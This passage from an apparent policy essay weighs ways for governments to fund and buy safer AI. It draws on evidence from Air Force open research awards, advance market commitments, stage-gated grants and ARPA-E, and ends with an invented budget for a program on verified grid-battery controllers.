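Suppose an opaque system costs $10 million and an interpretable one costs $12 million. If officials expect undiagnosed faults to cost $3 million with the opaque system and $0.5 million with the interpretable one, the totals are $13 million and $12.5 million, so the interpretable system is cheaper overall. But this result depends on the $3 million figure, which nobody knows how to estimate well. The proposal acknowledges that agencies would also need a ranking of how interpretable systems are, which doesn't exist yet. Until it does, suppliers could win contracts with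 reassuring explanations that have little to do with how their models work. The proposal suggests that NIST could start developing measures of interpretability.

The effect of purchasing rules also depends on how much the government buys. If a rule puts $300 million of the frontier company's sales at risk, its gap shrinks from $3.5 billion to $3.2 billion. A controller company that sells mostly to public utilities could easily lose more than $5 million in sales, which would be enough to make it switch.

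Britain is already trying to be an early customer. In August 2026 it opened the first competitions under a £100 million scheme to buy AI research from start-ups, according to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. Sovereign AI, the government unit responsible, wants to help young companies test their technology in real settings and then find other buyers. The scheme is mainly meant to promote growth, but a government could add a safety test to contracts like these.

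### What happened when the Air Force stopped specifying products

The strongest evidence on how a government should ask for new technology comes from the US Air Force's research awards to small companies. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of competition that the Air Force ran side by side from 2018. In conventional competitions, the Air Force named a specific product, such as a substitute for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In open competitions, companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

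Three officials scored each application, and the available budget determined how many companies won. Companies just above and just below the cutoff should be similar on average, so a difference in their later results is probably due to the award. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. The main analysis covered 2,283 companies that had never won such an award before.

| Later result | Effect of winning an open award | Relative to the sample average |
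|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the awards program | +11.4 percentage points | 69% |
| Venture capital investment | +12 points | 178% |
| At least one patent | +8.9 points | 79% |
| At least one highly original patent | +7 points | 194% |

Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these results, even though they were worth about $150,000 each, compared with $50,000 for open ones. Winning a conventional award did make a company more likely to win further awards from the same program. Officials dislike this because some companies depend on research awards and never produce anything the military uses.

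Open competitions attracted different companies, which were more likely to have venture capital already, but Howell and colleagues found that this was only part of the explanation. Open awards also helped companies that had previously applied to conventional competitions, and conventional awards led to more patents when the topic was less specific.

This evidence has limits. The study tracked companies, so a later contract may have been for a different product. One author worked for the Air Force. The awards were also tiny compared with the cost of developing a new kind of AI.

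The main caution for AI safety is that the open awards worked because companies often adapted something they were already developing for private customers, and could then show investors that the military was interested. A safer but less capable design may have no private customers, which is why a government would need to fund it. If the call for proposals were completely open, companies would probably offer safety features for products they already sell.

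A sensible compromise is to specify what evidence of safety is required and let researchers choose the method. DARPA's CLARA program specifies both. If a neural network with a verified monitor could meet CLARA's targets, DARPA would learn more by letting it compete.

### Promising to buy what does not exist

In an advance market commitment, a funder makes a binding promise to buy or subsidise a future product from any supplier whose version meets a written standard. If no version meets it, the funder pays nothing.

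The first large advance market commitment, in 2009, was for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia. Five governments promised $1.45 billion and the Gates Foundation $50 million. CGD, a global development think tank, reported in August 2026 that the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children by 2020 and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Some of those children might have received vaccines anyway, so these figures don't measure how much the commitment achieved. Only a handful of similar commitments have followed, which CGD attributes to their cost, the time they take to design and the shortage of institutions able to run them.

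In June 2026, the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* committed £150 million to buying new kinds of chip from start-ups and established British designers. The commitment isn't about safety, but it could help any AI design that runs badly on today's chips, the problem Hooker was concerned about.

The difficulty in committing to buy a safety product is writing the standard it must meet. Delaney suggests a commitment to buy devices that would let a data centre run trained models but not train new ones. A buyer can specify what such a device must do and how much it may cost. Nobody could write an equally clear standard for an interpretable frontier model.

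A verified battery controller falls between the two. The buyer could require a certificate that an independent checker accepts, but would also have to specify the world model. Otherwise a supplier could collect the money for a proof that is valid but useless because it assumes the grid never has a heatwave.

Promises of this kind also pay out too late to support much of the research. Azoulay and Li's *Scientific Grant Funding* (2022), a review of ways to pay for innovation, concludes that grants are likely to be the most effective support for early-stage work. It makes sense to use grants until somebody has a working prototype, and only then promise to buy the finished product.

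### Organisations that outlast a grant

Verification tools need years of maintenance, which a university team on a short grant can rarely provide. In 2025, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed "X-Labs", research organisations that would receive long-term funding instead of a separate grant for each project. Grantable, a site that lists funding opportunities, reports that the idea inspired a $1 billion NSF program.

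Some evidence from medicine supports longer funding. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) describes a study by Azoulay, Graff-Zivin and Manso that compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The institute gives longer grants and doesn't ask for early results. Its scientists produced more novel work, with more hits and more flops. But the institute also chooses its scientists differently, so the length of the grants may not be the cause.

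A permanent organisation can also carry on after it has stopped being useful, like the companies that depend on Air Force awards. It needs customers or outside reviewers who can end its funding.

*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends a looser arrangement in which government and AI companies form a research consortium with flexible funding. AI Forge is similar in some ways. When the White House announced the plan behind AI Forge, Joe O'Brien of IAPS wanted it to cover problems that industry neglects, such as how AI systems interact with one another. His colleague Jenny Marron worried that budget and staff cuts would make the plan hard to carry out.

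### When to stop a project

A stage gate is a review at which a funder decides whether a project gets more money. Britain planned one for its new AI labs. EPSRC's original call for proposals, *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, made about 80% of the money depend on it.

An invented example shows how reviewing projects early saves money. A funder backs ten projects that cost $10 million each, and one of them will work. Paying for all ten costs $100 million. If the funder instead reviews each project after spending $2 million on it, and stops seven of the nine failures, it spends $20 million before the reviews and $24 million to finish the other three projects, or $44 million in total.

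The review might also stop the one project that would have worked. If the chance that it survives is *q*, the average cost per success in millions is

(36 + 8*q*) / *q*

This comes to about $59 million when *q* is 0.7. When *q* is 0.39, it comes to $100 million, the same as paying for everything. A fairly poor review can therefore still save money, but one that mostly rejects unusual ideas does not.

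Franzoni and Veugelers cite evidence of that risk. A study by Azoulay and Greenblatt of the most common type of NIH grant found that scientists who had taken more risks were 4% to 9.5% less likely to have their grants renewed. Franzoni and Veugelers add that gates work best when a project can start small and be tested quickly. AI research often meets this condition, though a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

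ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version of DARPA, has used this approach since 2009. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) shows from the agency's internal records that staff often changed projects' budgets or deadlines, and responded more strongly to bad performance than to good. Projects that they cut back produced less in the short term than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. The staff may have correctly identified weak projects, but the cuts themselves may also have reduced output. ARIA went further and cancelled its machine learning competition before choosing a winner, when stopping costs the least.

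### Does the ARPA model work?

Program managers at ARPA-E choose projects themselves and seem willing to take risks. Goldstein and Kearney found that the managers tended to fund proposals that expert reviewers disagreed about, without a significant loss in short-term performance. Committees tend to avoid risk. Franzoni and Veugelers report that at one Danish foundation, individual reviewers scored novel proposals about the same as others, but after panel meetings the novel ones were 7% to 9% less likely to be funded.

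However, giving staff the freedom to fund risky projects isn't enough. From 1990 to 2006, the NSF let its staff fund such projects without outside review. The projects did very well, but the staff spent only a small part of the money available for them.

The best study of results is less encouraging about adoption. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 clean-energy start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with rejected applicants, start-ups funded by another part of the Department of Energy, and other young companies, 1,287 in all. ARPA-E's companies later patented at about twice the rate of similar ones, after adjusting for age, type of technology, and earlier patents and investment. In a smaller sample of closely matched companies, the plausible range was 1.5 to 3.2 times.

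The same companies showed no clear advantage in raising venture capital, surviving, being bought or going public. They did better than rejected applicants, but that comparison is misleading because the rejected companies did unusually badly, raising only about a quarter as much venture capital as other start-ups with similar profiles.

With 25 companies, a real benefit could easily go unnoticed. The estimate for venture capital ranged from 0.7 to 5.1 times that of similar companies. Goldstein and colleagues also couldn't rule out that ARPA-E's managers were good at spotting companies that would file patents anyway. Still, the study is more informative than totals of spending and private investment. AAU (2026), an association of research universities, reports that ARPA-E has spent $4.21 billion and that its projects have attracted nearly $15.2 billion in private money, but those totals don't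 show how much the projects would have raised without ARPA-E.

In a 2019 paper on the promises and challenges of the ARPA model, Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney argued that the model suits research with a clear mission, on young technologies, in fields where people struggle to find support for good ideas. AI-assisted verification of physical systems fits this description well, while making language models more capable does not, because companies already spend vast sums on it. But the ARPA-E results suggest that even where the model suits the research, a program needs a plan for getting companies to buy what it produces.

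### One possible program

A program that combines the better-supported features might aim to produce verified controllers for grid batteries. This invented budget covers six years:

| Part | Cost |
|---|---|
| Open call: 20 teams get $1m each for six months | $20m |
| Five teams that pass the gate get $6m each for two years | $30m |
| A permanent organisation maintains shared tools, at $5m a year | $30m |
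| Independent evaluators and a red team | $10m |
| The first eight companies to adopt a successful design get $5m each | $40m, paid only on success |
| **Total** | **$130m** |

Grid operators and the evaluators would publish the test before the call for proposals opens. A controller would need a certificate covering a wide range of conditions, including heatwaves, and would have to withstand a red team's attacks. It would run beside an ordinary controller so everyone could see how much performance was lost. Teams could use any method, including a large neural network with a simple backup.

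The program manager would choose the teams and could back proposals that reviewers disagreed on. At the gate, each team would have to show a small working controller, though the manager could save one or two promising projects that had missed their targets. All the code would be public so that later companies could switch at lower cost. The $5 million payments match the controller company's gap. They can be this small because grants would already have paid for the riskiest research.

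Howell and colleagues' results support leaving the choice of method open, and ARPA-E's experience supports the manager's freedom. The evidence for the payments to adopters is weaker, but they address the problem that ARPA-E's start-ups still faced after their research succeeded.

The program's weakest point is that it would do little to change frontier models. Even if its tools let the frontier company switch at no cost, the company would lose $3 billion in revenue and save only $0.5 billion. That $2.5 billion gap is almost twenty times the program's budget. To close it, the company's savings on assurance and liability would have to increase sixfold. A research program cannot bring that about, but legislators and courts could, by making AI companies pay for more of the harm their systems cause.
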